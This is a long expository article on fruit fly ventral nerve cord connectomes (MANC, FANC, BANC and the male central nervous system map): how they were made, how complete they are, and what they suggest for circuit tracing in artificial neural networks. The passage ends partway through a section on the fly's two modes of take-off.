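# The fruit fly nerve cord connectome as a precedent for complete circuit tracing in neural networks

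## Wiring maps of nervous systems and circuits in neural networks

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists published the first in 1986, for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Since 2023 they have produced several for the ventral nerve cord of the adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. The cord is the part of the central nervous system in the fly's body, and it controls the legs, wings and abdomen, much like a vertebrate's spinal cord.

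*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which presents a joint map of one female fly's brain and cord, reports that the fly has about a hundred million synaptic connections, compared with between a thousand and ten thousand in the earlier complete connectomes of worms, sea squirts and comb jellies. The first full map of a male fly's nerve cord alone contains over 23,000 neurons, more than 10 million sites that send signals, 74 million that receive them, and 44 metres of branches, according to Seggewisse and Winding (2024) in *Mapping the fly nerve cord*.

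Artificial neural networks are named after biological ones, and some of the people who study them have adopted the biologists' ambition to trace the connections inside a network and say what they do. They have an advantage over fly biologists, because the computer that runs an artificial network already stores every connection as a number. In the fruit fly nerve cord, biologists have come a long way towards a full map of something that produces behaviour. How good a precedent this is depends a lot on what "full" means.

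### From a fly's brain to its muscles

A neuron collects signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own signal through another branch, the axon. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes the nervous system as a relay from sensation to action, in which a single cell may connect to thousands of others at contact points called synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a transmitter that either excites the receiving neuron (makes it more likely to fire an electrical pulse, or spike) or inhibits it. In the fly, one sending site usually faces several receiving sites, which is why there are 10 million sending sites but 74 million receiving sites.

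Descending neurons carry commands from the brain into the nerve cord. Cheong, Eichler and colleagues found in *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* that these neurons seldom connect directly to motor neurons, which make the muscles contract. Local circuits in the cord usually connect the two, and they also receive signals from sensors in the body. Ascending neurons carry information about the cord's current activity back to the brain.

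The fly's escape jump uses one of the shortest paths from sensory input to movement. An approaching object excites certain visual neurons, which excite a descending neuron called the giant fibre. A spike in the giant fibre then triggers take-off through a motor neuron in the nerve cord. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, followed this path in a simulation of 172,433 neurons that they built from the female map. They took all the cell parameters unchanged from an earlier brain model. When they stimulated one type of visual neuron, the giant fibre fired about 45 times a second, but it did not fire in a control network that kept each neuron's number of connections and shuffled its partners.

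The simulated signal then stopped between the giant fibre and the jump motor neuron. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses from the first cell to the second, half a percent of the motor neuron's input. In a living fly, the two cells are also electrically connected through channels called gap junctions, which the connectome leaves out. When the team added a connection by hand to stand for them, the motor neuron responded. The map included every cell on the path and the chemical synapses between them, but it could not be used to predict the jump without the gap junctions.

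### Weights, activations and the residual stream

An artificial network consists of units, also called neurons, in layers. When the network processes an input, each unit takes on a number, its activation. In a simple network a unit's activation depends on the layer before it:

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit *i* in the earlier layer, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from *i* to *j*, and $b_j$ is a constant. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit excites another, or inhibits it if the weight is negative. Weights normally stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. So weights correspond roughly to synapses, and activations to the firing of neurons.

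Large language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which move information from one token's vector to another's, and from blocks of units much like those in the formula above, which work on each token separately.

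Because everything goes into one running sum, a component in an early layer can directly affect a component many layers later, so there are many more possible connections to trace than in a network where each layer acts only on the next. Attention heads also have fixed weights but recalculate for each text how much each token should draw on each of the others, so the routes between tokens vary from text to text.

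### What interpretability researchers call a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs by examining its internals. According to *Mechanistic?* (2024), a history of the term, Chris Olah coined it and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 and 2021. In the opening essay, *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues asked what picture would emerge if people were willing to "spend thousands of hours tracing through every neuron and its connections", which is close to a connectomics project. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remembers Olah's programme as one of the first systematic attempts to understand all of a network's pieces.

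The essay defines two terms that the field still uses. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to some property of the input. This direction is a weighted combination of the layer's units, often a single unit. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Olah and colleagues' best example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. One early layer contains curve detectors, each of which responds to curves at a particular angle with a radius of around 60 pixels. The layers before it contain cruder curve detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each crude detector to each full one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. If both respond to the same angle, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the full detector becomes active when the crude ones respond to matching pieces of curve along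 its length. If they respond to opposite angles, the weights are negative. Olah and colleagues worked out this procedure by reading the weights. They then used only their understanding of it to set all the weights of a replacement for the curve detectors by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original.

This is strong evidence, and better than most of what biologists can get, since nobody can rebuild part of a fly from a description and see if it works. But it isn't a complete account of even this one family of units, because the same authors mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. In *Visualizing Weights*, a later article in the thread, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) also say that they generally looked at the largest weights and did not know how much of the explanation the long tail of small ones might hold.

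*Zoom In* draws on biology throughout, though more on cell biology than on wiring maps. Its three central claims are that features are the basic units of networks, that weights join them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. These are modelled on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. The authors chose this model partly because Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, which gave them a precedent for stating a strong view that might fail. They took methods from neuroscience, such as showing a unit artificial stimuli and charting its responses. They also conceded that some units respond to several unrelated things, which is a serious problem for any plan to go through a network unit by unit. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists the three claims, originally presented as speculative, as the main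 assumptions of the field.

The meaning of "circuit" has since changed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses "circuit discovery" to mean finding a minimal subset of the network's computational graph that is responsible for a specific behaviour. This method starts with a behaviour and removes whatever it doesn't need, whereas Olah and colleagues started with the network's parts and worked outwards. A researcher could find a hundred circuits in the newer sense and leave most of the network unexamined. Working outwards from the parts doesn't guarantee a complete account either, but it is the only one of the two approaches that leads towards one.

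### Four senses of "complete"

People in both fields call a map or an analysis complete when they mean quite different things. At least four are worth keeping apart.

| Sense of "complete" | A connectome | A network's weight file, with the code that runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit listed | The aim | Yes, exactly |
| Every connection listed | The aim, for chemical synapses | Yes, exactly |
| Every strength and dynamic property known | No; synapse counts and predicted transmitters stand in for them | Yes, exactly |
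| Every behaviour explained | Open | Open |

Researchers can measure how close the fly maps come to the first two. For a neural network, the first two require no extra work if its neurons are the right units to list, which many researchers doubt.

The two fields differ most in the third row. For the fly, Voss and colleagues' claim that a connectome shows neuroscientists only which weights are not zero is now a little too harsh. The maps also give the number of synapses in each connection, a rough guide to its strength, and software can predict each neuron's transmitter from the images, which suggests whether it excites or inhibits. These predictions can be wrong. The simulation by Minnick and colleagues treated as excitatory a pair of large neurons that actually inhibit the fly's centre for learning about odours, because the software had assigned them the wrong transmitter. Synapse counts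 also don't show how a cell responds over time, or how chemicals such as dopamine alter a whole circuit.

There is little agreement on what would count as an explanation of how a brain works, and neuroscientists have argued for years over whether a wiring map could provide one. In a 2012 debate at Columbia University, recounted in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Sebastian Seung argued that a connectome could reveal the brain's computations. J. Anthony Movshon replied that one could know every connection and still not understand how electrical signals become thought and behaviour. Artificial networks strengthen Movshon's side, at least as a warning, because their owners know every connection and its strength but still have to work out how the network computes.

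Jain and Lichtman propose redefining understanding as prediction. People would understand a neural circuit to the extent that they can simulate its activity, predict what happens when some neurons stop firing, and generate realistic artificial wiring diagrams. These tests are demanding for a fly, but the first two are trivial for an artificial network, since people can run it, or delete a unit and run it again. By that standard, anyone who has downloaded a language model already understands most of it, which can't be right.

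According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), interpretability researchers assume that an algorithm simpler than the full network can explain the network's behaviour. They have not settled what form this simpler account should take, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Finding the parts that matter is not enough, according to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024). In its example, neuroscientists had long known where the brain's speech circuits lie, but they understood what each part did only after someone proposed the steps of the computation.

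### Who has compared the two

The direct comparison with connectomes goes back at least to 2021. Besides the remark by Voss and colleagues, Olah's short note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains why neural networks are so much easier to study than brains. One heading reads "Not only do you have the connectome, you have the weights!" The other advantages include being able to record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise and edit any connection at will. Unlike neuroscientists, whose animals eventually die, researchers can also work on exactly the same network as their colleagues.

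That last contrast is weaker for flies than for most animals, because researchers have matched descending and ascending neurons between individual flies across three datasets. Another item on the list, the small number of neurons, does not apply to large language models. Olah pointed out that the early layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for a small group of people to study every one, while the human primary visual cortex has some 150 million.

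*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a survey of what neuroscience might offer AI safety, includes a table that lists connectomics and the circuit analysis of neural networks as parallel methods. It agrees with Olah about access, but it also lists differences that favour the brain. Networks seem to store information in a more tangled way, and brains may be easier to interpret because they have a modular layout, with similar neurons often close together. Many nervous systems also run in loops and can be naturally described as systems evolving through time, while a transformer has no such natural description. This difference matters when applying lessons from how a fly walks to a language model, because walking is rhythmic.

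Another, less discussed mismatch is that a connectome records wiring without activity, while most circuit methods for neural networks need to run the network or at least see its internal states. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes this requirement before trying the harder task of giving a language model only the weights, written out as text. That is the nearest equivalent to having a connectome and no live fly, and hardly anyone in interpretability works that way. The shared vocabulary can also mislead. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024) apply connectome methods to artificial networks in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, but a *functional* connectome maps functional connections between brain regions, not synapses.

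None of these works uses the nerve cord. The only paper that seems to compare it with artificial networks is *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026), a study of which neurons in a simulated cord are enough to produce walking. In one sentence, they write that automated circuit discovery in artificial networks has the same goal of isolating the part responsible for a behaviour, and faces the same difficulty, that components which look minor individually can be necessary together. Their evidence that ranking neurons one at a time fails for this reason comes from synthetic test systems, though. In the simulated walking circuit, removing any one of the three interneurons (cells that link other neurons) was enough to make the circuit fail the test for walking.

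## How the nerve cord was mapped, and how complete the map is

MANC (Male Adult Nerve Cord) was the first map for which biologists traced neurons throughout a fly's nerve cord rather than just a few. Takemura, Hayworth and colleagues made the map and described their methods in *A Connectome of the Male Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord* (2023). They chose a male partly because only males make some movements, such as those that produce courtship song, and partly because another group already had a partially traced female cord. Most of the gaps in the finished map result from a particular step in this work.

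### From a fly to a stack of images

The team removed the brain, neck and nerve cord of a five-day-old male fly in one piece, but imaged only the cord. They fixed the tissue chemically and stained it with osmium, uranium and lead, heavy metals that make membranes and synapses stand out in an electron microscope. Then they dried it, set it in resin and X-rayed it to look for damage.

The microscope used to map the nerve cord scans the face of a block of tissue with an electron beam and records an image with pixels 8 nanometres across. It then shaves 8 nanometres off the face with a beam of gallium ions and scans the fresh surface. Thousands of repetitions give a three-dimensional image made of cubes, or voxels, 8 nanometres on each side. The thinnest branches of a fly's neurons are only tens of nanometres wide, so a much coarser image would lose them.

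The cord is more than half a millimetre long and up to a quarter of a millimetre wide, which is too big for an ion beam to shave without leaving artefacts. The team therefore used an oiled diamond knife, heated to 90 °C, to cut it crosswise into 26 slabs, each 25 micrometres thick. They used 25 of the slabs, which seven microscopes imaged in parallel over six months. Each slab took roughly 3,000 rounds of scanning and shaving.

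Because the cord was cut into slabs, a neuron that runs along it crosses a seam every 25 micrometres. Software first aligned the images within each slab and corrected for places where the ion beam had removed slightly too much or too little. It then located the two cut surfaces of each slab, flattened them, and warped neighbouring slabs until the structures on either side of the seam met. Where the software located a surface incorrectly, people fixed it by hand. Even then, the images near the seams were poor enough to interrupt the tracing. For the two finer resolutions, the team therefore replaced the images within five voxels of each seam with synthetic ones from a generative neural network, which make up a very small part of the data the tracing software used.

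### From images to a wiring diagram

The next step is to work out which voxels belong to the same cell. Takemura and colleagues used flood-filling networks, artificial neural networks that start from a point inside a cell and expand outwards, predicting which neighbouring voxels belong to it. They ran the networks at resolutions of 32, 16 and 8 nanometres. They had trained the 32 and 16 nanometre versions on 111 stretches of neuron that people had already corrected in the hemibrain, an earlier map of part of a female fly's brain.

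The networks produce many pieces, and a further step joins those that seem to belong together. This step can wrongly join two cells (a false merge) or leave a branch detached from its cell (a false split). The team worried more about large merges, because people take a long time to separate several tangled neurons. So they marked cell bodies, fibres in the neck and bundles in the nerves by hand, and the software had to keep the marked objects separate. It also could not join two objects that were each larger than ten million voxels. The team reports that these rules saved a lot of proofreading.

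Another network searched for sending sites, each of which contains a T-shaped structure called a T-bar. Software then searched around each T-bar for the receiving sites opposite it. Each pair of a T-bar and a receiving site counts as one synaptic link.

Human proofreaders then corrected the tracing. The two halves of the nerve cord are mirror images, so they could expect every neuron to have a partner on the other side. If a neuron had no partner, or lacked a branch that its partner had, they knew where to look for a mistake. The hemibrain covers mostly one side of the brain, so this check was seldom possible there.

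*A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* (2020), the hemibrain paper whose methods MANC largely follows, defines a neuron as "traced" if all its main branches within the imaged volume have been reconstructed. This definition doesn't require the twigs, where most of a fly neuron's receiving sites are.

Finally, the team trained the network that predicts transmitters. They had 187 neurons with known transmitters, of which 67 release acetylcholine, 55 GABA and 65 glutamate, and they kept a fifth for validation. For each neuron, they averaged the predictions over all its sending sites and took the most likely transmitter. The network could predict only these three transmitters, so it could not correctly label a neuron that releases something else, such as dopamine.

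### Three more maps

The first detailed account of a female cord, FANC (Female Adult Nerve Cord), came a year after MANC. In *Connectomic reconstruction of a female Drosophila ventral nerve cord* (2024), Azevedo, Lesser and colleagues report about 45 million synapses and 14,600 neuronal cell bodies. FANC was imaged with a different technique from MANC. A machine cuts the tissue into very thin sections and collects them on a reel of tape, and an electron beam then passes through each section.

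The two groups also organised proofreading differently, according to The Transmitter's *New connectomes fly beyond the brain*. For MANC, the Janelia Research Campus hired and trained proofreaders and kept the data private until they had finished. The FANC group opened its data to fly researchers, who volunteered to correct the neurons they cared about, so some parts of the cord are much more thoroughly proofread than others. *Systematic annotation of a complete adult male Drosophila nerve cord connectome*, a companion paper to MANC, reports that by 2024, 5,576 of FANC's neurons had received preliminary proofreading and 222 had received high-quality proofreading. That is a small share of the cord, but volunteers had spent much of their effort on the cells that move the animal. FANC connects 69 leg motor neurons to the 1,546 neurons directly upstream of them through 212,190 synapses. It may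 therefore be more useful for studying what drives a leg muscle than its overall state suggests.

Both of these maps stop at the neck. BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord) maps a female's brain and cord together. Minnick and colleagues used it in their simulation, and it appeared in *Nature* in June 2026 with *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. The team cut the fly's nervous system into 7,010 sections about 45 nanometres thick and imaged them with 4-nanometre pixels, finer than MANC's. They lost ten sections completely and parts of another 30. No two of the ten were adjacent, which matters because a branch is much harder to follow across two missing sections in a row than across one. Before the fly was sectioned, the team tested it in a Y-shaped maze, where it turned right at 70% of 582 choices, a stronger bias to one side than almost all of the other flies they tested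 showed.

The most recent map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, after an October 2025 preprint titled *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. The method is close to MANC's, and the fly came from the same batch as the MANC fly, with the same genetic background and upbringing. The team dissected hundreds of males, examined 44 in detail with X-rays and kept the best one. They cut it into 66 slabs, 31 of them from the nerve cord, and imaged them with seven microscopes over 13 months. The preprint describes 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. By September the figures were 166,700 and 11,710, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, so the team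 was still making small revisions after calling the map complete.

| Map | Animal and tissue | Neurons | Synaptic links detected | Links with both sides identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANC | Male, nerve cord | over 23,000 | 74 million | 44.4% |
| FANC | Female, nerve cord | 14,600 cell bodies | about 45 million | partly proofread |
| BANC | Female, brain and cord | 155,916 | 218 million | 18% |
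| Male central nervous system | Male, brain and cord | about 166,700 | 312 million | 40.1% |

### What the proofreading cost

Most of the labour in all four projects went into correcting the software's errors. For BANC, 155 academics, employees of specialist companies and members of the public each made at least 100 corrections. Together they worked about 38.6 person-years over three and a half years. The male central nervous system took 29 trained proofreaders three years, which Berg and colleagues estimate at 44 person-years. At 1,800 hours per person-year, each neuron took a little under half an hour in both projects.

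The amount of editing varies widely between neurons, and long neurons that pass through the neck need much more than average. *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons* reports that 3,874 neck fibres in FANC received 117,450 edits, or about 30 each, though some of those edits were part of general work on the dataset.

Half an hour per neuron is fast by the standards of the field, and it was possible only because the proofreaders ignored most of the fragments that the software produced. In the male map, they tried to attach every loose fragment with at least 100 synaptic connections, or at least 50 in the central brain and one optic lobe. When they finished, 84.6 million fragments remained unattached, nearly all of them tiny.

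To go further, Berg and colleagues trained a program called AutoProof on the proofreaders' earlier decisions. They applied it to fragments in the central brain and nerve cord with ten or more synapses and accepted only its highest-confidence proposals, aiming for an error rate of about 3%. AutoProof attached about 200,000 fragments, which they estimate would have taken one person four years at 200 fragments a day. This raised the share of completed links by about 1.3%. At the same pace, one person would need around 1,700 years to look at all the remaining fragments. This is why nobody has carried on to 100%, though automation will presumably reduce the time needed.

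### Why the neuron counts differ

MANC has over 23,000 neurons and FANC has 14,600, mainly because the teams counted different things. FANC's figure covers only neurons whose cell bodies lie in the cord. MANC's also includes neurons whose axons enter the cord from elsewhere. About 1,300 of these are descending neurons, with cell bodies in the brain, and about 6,600 are sensory neurons, with cell bodies in the legs, wings and other parts of the body. *Systematic annotation of a complete adult male Drosophila nerve cord connectome* reports that MANC has 15,765 neurons without these two groups.

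That still leaves a gap of more than a thousand, probably in large part because FANC is missing some of the abdominal end of the cord. Each sex also has some neurons that the other lacks. The BANC team estimates that there are up to 763 of these in the male cord and about 600 in the female.

MANC is also missing some sensory neurons because dissection damaged the nerves, particularly those of the legs. The team recovered only 5,484 of an estimated 6,500 sensory neurons from the thorax, or 84%. The roughly 1,000 missing neurons are among those that carry information about what the legs and wings are doing. BANC includes a larger share of its sensory neurons, which is one reason its nerve cord contains more neurons than MANC's.

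The difference of nearly 11,000 neurons between the two maps that include a brain has more to do with the eyes. BANC is missing about 9,390 cells, none of them in the nerve cord, because it lacks the lamina, the outermost layer of the fly's visual system, and the tiny cluster of nerve cells that serves the simple eyes on top of the head. The BANC paper says that the male map lacks the lamina too, but Berg and colleagues describe tuning their synapse detector on the lamina, so at least some of it must be in their map.

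With these exceptions, the fly maps are nearly complete as lists of cells. In the male map, 98.9% of the 141,780 nuclei that software identified as belonging to neurons are attached to a proofread neuron, and most of the others probably belong to neurons that people have proofread but not yet joined to their cell bodies. In BANC, the team marked every fibre in two cross-sections of the neck, 3,730 in all, and proofread 3,686 of them.

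### How much of the wiring the maps contain

They are much further from listing every connection. By the map-makers' own measure, the map of the male's brain and nerve cord includes 40.1% of the connections, although UKRI, the British public research funder, announced in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* that scientists had mapped "every connection".

That measure, connection completeness, is the share of the synaptic links detected by the software for which both the sending and receiving sites belong to an identified neuron. If either end sits on a loose fragment, the map shows that a synapse exists but not which two cells it connects, so the link can't be used to trace a circuit. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* reports 125 million synaptic connections for the male map, which is 40.1% of the 312 million links detected. The published total apparently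 leaves out links that lack an identified neuron at one or both ends.

In the male map, 94% of sending sites belong to proofread neurons, but only 42% of receiving sites do. Berg and colleagues explain that sending sites are usually on thicker branches, which are easier for software and people to follow. Receiving sites are mostly on fine twigs, and a twig that the software has cut off from its neuron may carry only a couple of them. The roughly 180 million unassigned receiving sites are spread over 84.6 million fragments, or about two per fragment.

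Takemura and colleagues published the same figures for each region of MANC in 2023:

| Region of the nerve cord | Sending sites in traced neurons | Receiving sites in traced neurons | Links with both ends in traced neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (six regions) | 86–90% | 38–48% | 33–43% |
| Neck muscles | 96–97% | 36% | 35% |
| Halteres (balancing organs behind the wings) | 97% | 47% | 46% |
| Abdomen | 96% | 54% | 52% |
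| Wings | 97% | 55% | 53–54% |
| Ovoids (a pair of small regions) | 97–98% | 62–63% | 60–62% |

The map assigns both ends of at most 62% of the links in any region, and the regions with the highest percentages are small. The six leg regions hold two-thirds of all the receiving sites in the cord, but the map assigns both ends of little more than a third of their links. This is unfortunate because walking is one of the behaviours that people most want to explain with the map. The average for the whole cord in 2023, weighted by each region's share of receiving sites, was about 42%.

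Later figures are not much higher. The BANC paper gives 44.4% for MANC, which may reflect further proofreading or a slightly different calculation. It also gives 41.9% for the best-known map of a whole female brain and 35.3% for the hemibrain. The leading fly maps therefore cluster around 40%, including the map of the male central nervous system, even after three years of full-time proofreading.

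BANC is well below the others, with 74% of sending sites, 23% of receiving sites and 18% of links. Its count of identified cells includes some fragments barely large enough to classify. But the project publishes its data while the work continues. The 18% also covers both the brain and the cord, and in late 2025 Berg and colleagues described BANC's nerve cord as further along than the rest of the dataset, so the figure for the cord alone is probably higher.

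Connection completeness also counts only links that the software detected, so missed synapses don't lower the score. To measure how many were missed in BANC, experts marked every synaptic link in 16 small blocks of tissue, six of them in the nerve cord, without seeing the software's results. The software had detected 78% of the real links (its recall), and 87% of the links it detected were real (its precision). If real and false links are equally likely to have both ends identified, BANC identifies both ends of about 14% of real links (0.78 × 0.18). For the male map, with a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.81, the same calculation gives about 32%.

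BANC's detector finds some types of synapse less reliably than average. It relies on recognising the receiving site, and it finds only about 37 outgoing links for each Kenyon cell, a type of neuron the fly uses to learn about odours, compared with around 200 in an earlier map of the brain. The team suspects that it also misses connections between the axons of sensory neurons, which would matter more for the nerve cord. About 2% of the detected links run from a neuron to itself, and the team expects most of these to be false, with the wrong cell identified as the sender.

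The maps are still useful despite these gaps, because the missing synapses seem to be a fairly even sample of the whole. The BANC team compared how each cell type divides its synapses among its partners in their map and in others, and the proportions agreed closely even though the maps differ greatly in completeness. If every connection loses a similar fraction of its synapses, the ratios between connections stay about the same. This leaves open what happens to weak connections.

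### What 35% means for a single connection

In the left front-leg region of MANC, traced neurons contain 86% of the sending sites and 39% of the receiving sites. Both ends are in traced neurons for 35% of the links, which is close to the product of the first two figures. Berg and colleagues also found this pattern in the male map.

Now suppose that one neuron in this region makes $n$ synapses onto another, and that each of them has the same chance $p$ of being in the map, whatever happens to the others. The chance that the map shows no connection at all between the two cells is

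$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.35$, the map misses a ten-synapse connection about 1% of the time ($0.65^{10} \approx 0.013$), a five-synapse connection 12% of the time, a two-synapse connection 42% of the time, and a single-synapse connection 65% of the time. On these assumptions, the map reliably shows which neurons are strongly connected but often misses weak connections, so it is a poor guide to which neurons are not connected at all.

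Analysts often also discard connections with fewer than a minimum number of synapses, because the weakest connections in the data include many false positives, as *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* explains. The minimum applies to the synapses recorded in the map, which are only some of those in the fly. A connection with ten real synapses will have three or four in the map on average. A minimum of five would exclude that connection about three times in four, and would exclude one with twenty real synapses about 12% of the time. A lower minimum would keep more real connections, but also more false ones.

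The synapses between two neurons are not really independent, though. Several may sit on the same twig, and if that twig is detached from its neuron in the map, they are all lost. If all ten are on one twig, the chance of missing the connection is the chance of losing that twig, which could be as high as 65%. The actual chance is probably much nearer to 1%, at least for a typical pair of cells. The fragments left over in the male map carry about two receiving sites each on average, and proofreaders have already dealt with most of the big ones, so a ten-synapse connection will usually be spread over several twigs.

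Uneven tracing is a more serious problem. Berg and colleagues measured the share of each neuron's outgoing links that end on a traced cell, and found that it varied a good deal between neurons in the same part of the nervous system. An average does not show this variation. If half the neurons in a region had 60% of their links in the map and the other half had only 10%, the average would be 35%, but the chance of missing a ten-synapse connection would be 17%, compared with 1% if every neuron had 35%. Nearly all the missed connections would be among the badly traced neurons. To claim that two particular cells are *not* connected, a researcher needs to know how well those two cells were traced.

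Comparing the two sides of the cord also helps reveal missed connections, because a real connection should usually appear on both. If misses were independent, the map would very rarely lose a ten-synapse connection on both sides, but Berg and colleagues found that technical errors tend to affect both sides of the same animal together. Comparison with a second animal is a better check. Researchers can now do this because several maps exist, provided they can tell errors in a map from real differences between flies.

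### What the microscope does not record

The completeness figures cover only chemical synapses, so even a map that reached 100% would be missing gap junctions, the electrical connections that Minnick and colleagues had to add by hand. At a gap junction, the membranes of the two cells come within a few nanometres of each other, which is too close for 8-nanometre voxels to show reliably.

The images also don't show which receptors the receiving cell has. In flies, glutamate excites some cells and inhibits others, depending on the receptor, so even a correct transmitter prediction doesn't always determine whether a connection is positive or negative. The prediction also assumes that each neuron releases one fast transmitter, an assumption the BANC team made knowing that some neurons release more than one.

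Ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane, are invisible too. They largely determine whether a cell responds to a given input with a single spike, a burst or nothing, and how quickly it recovers. So two neurons with the same shape and partners could still behave differently.

The images also give some hints about which cells release neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine, serotonin and various small proteins that can spread beyond the synapse. The small proteins travel in large, dark packets that are visible under a microscope. But the images don't show which cells respond to neuromodulators, or when. Software can also misread these hints. BANC's transmitter network labelled many neurons that release small proteins as serotonin cells, and the team warns users to treat its serotonin predictions with caution.

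The wiring does not show every difference between neurons. A type of neuron in the fly's brain called LHPV6q1 has different electrical properties in males and females, including how often it fires without any stimulus, but Berg and colleagues found no difference in its connections between the sexes.

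## What the wiring diagram alone shows about control

A map of the nerve cord can show which cells lie between the brain and the muscles, even if most synapses are unassigned. In *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output* (final version July 2026), Cheong and colleagues traced the routes from 1,328 descending neurons to 733 motor neurons in MANC, the map of a male fly's nerve cord. They often relied on other people's experiments to know what a particular cell does, but did not simulate the circuits or stimulate any flies themselves.

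Most routes from descending neurons to motor neurons are indirect. Descending neurons typically supply only about 7% of a motor neuron's input. The main exception is the neck, where some motor neurons get up to 60% of their input directly from descending neurons. For most muscles, then, a list of these direct connections explains little, and an explanation has to trace the paths through the cord's 13,000 or so interneurons.

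### Modules for legs and wings

Cheong and colleagues used the Infomap algorithm to divide the cord's neurons into communities, leaving out the descending, sensory and motor neurons. Infomap models a walker that moves at random from neuron to neuron and is more likely to follow connections with more synapses. A community is a set of neurons in which the walker tends to stay for a long time. The team found 37, of which 18 contained at least 50 neurons. Six match the six legs, and most of the others serve the wings, halteres, neck or abdomen. The largest, with about 1,800 neurons, has little direct contact with motor neurons but is the strongest outside source of input to most of the other communities.

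In the reviews published alongside *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, one *eLife* reviewer doubted that the communities are real, because such an algorithm can divide any network. The team replied that most of the communities have far more connections inside than between them, and that they had tried several methods and chosen Infomap because each of its communities connected with a narrow set of motor neurons. If anything, this second point weakens their case, because if they chose the method for separating the motor systems, the separation can't also count as evidence that the cord is organised that way. They also cautioned that the communities need further checking.

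The leg communities are more credible than the rest because a simple count supports them. Over 75% of the input to leg motor neurons comes from interneurons confined to the region of a single leg. Each leg has about 1,200 of these interneurons, and the team matched about half of them to counterparts in the other legs. They used the matched cells to build a "standard leg connectome", a circuit that repeats six times with small differences.

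Inhibition dominates this circuit. Some of its neurons inhibit the motor neurons that extend the tibia, a segment of the leg, others inhibit the ones that flex it, and the two sets also inhibit each other. This could help one muscle relax while its opponent contracts. Between legs, however, most connections are excitatory, whereas earlier models of insect walking assumed that the circuits for different legs mainly inhibit each other. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the excitatory connections may end on inhibitory neurons, which would make the wiring consistent with those models. The map also shows no strong connection between the left and right middle legs, although they had expected one.

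Dissection had left about 49% of the leg motor neurons with signs of degeneration, compared with 5% of the others, which the same reviewer called unfortunate. The team replied that they had matched all but one of the front-leg motor neurons to cells in FANC, the female map. These matches show that the cells are present, but not that their inputs are complete. The team also attributed most of the differences between the legs' circuits to poor reconstruction of these cells, so the map is weak evidence on whether the circuits for the front, middle and hind legs really differ.

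The wings work differently. Large power muscles make the thorax vibrate about 200 times a second, while their motor neurons fire only about five times a second and set how much power the muscles produce. Small steering muscles adjust the angle of each wing and must act at the right moment in every beat. In the map, the power motor neurons share input from 42 interneurons. Each interneuron makes an average of 22 synapses onto each motor neuron, and together they provide between 7% and 23% of each motor neuron's input. This fits an older proposal, based on recordings, that power motor neurons add up many small inputs and therefore fire at staggered times.

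The steering motor neurons have stronger inputs that differ between left and right. Some of these inputs probably pass through gap junctions. The team measured how much of the cells' surfaces touched to guess which cells are electrically connected.

### Predicting what a cell does

Cheong and colleagues also used the map to guess the roles of individual descending neurons. DNa02 was already known to turn a walking fly towards the side on which it is active. They estimated how strongly DNa02 reaches each leg muscle through all routes combined and looked for other neurons with a similar pattern. The best match among the known types was DNg13, which other researchers had associated with reaching. The wiring suggested that DNa02 shortens the stride on the inside of a turn, while DNg13 crosses to the other side of the body and lengthens the stride on the outside. A separate study has since confirmed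 that DNg13 has a role in turning.

This is a success, but a reviewer asked how the team had measured the similarity. They answered that they had used the Euclidean distance between the two patterns. They added that nobody had yet tested this kind of connectivity estimate against function, and that readers should not make too much of it.

The predictions also depend on which connections excite and which inhibit, and a single error can reverse the predicted movement. The team checked the software's transmitter predictions by staining for the relevant genes in a panel of descending neurons. They confirmed 23 of 28 predictions of acetylcholine and nine of ten of glutamate, but only three of nine of GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter. The software had not been trained on any descending neurons, so it may do better on other cells.

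### Two ways to take off

A fly that sees something approaching can jump at once with its wings tucked in, or raise its wings first, which takes longer but gives a steadier flight. The giant fibre triggers the quick jump by exciting the jump motor neuron, and it also excites an interneuron that activates the muscles that pull the wings down.

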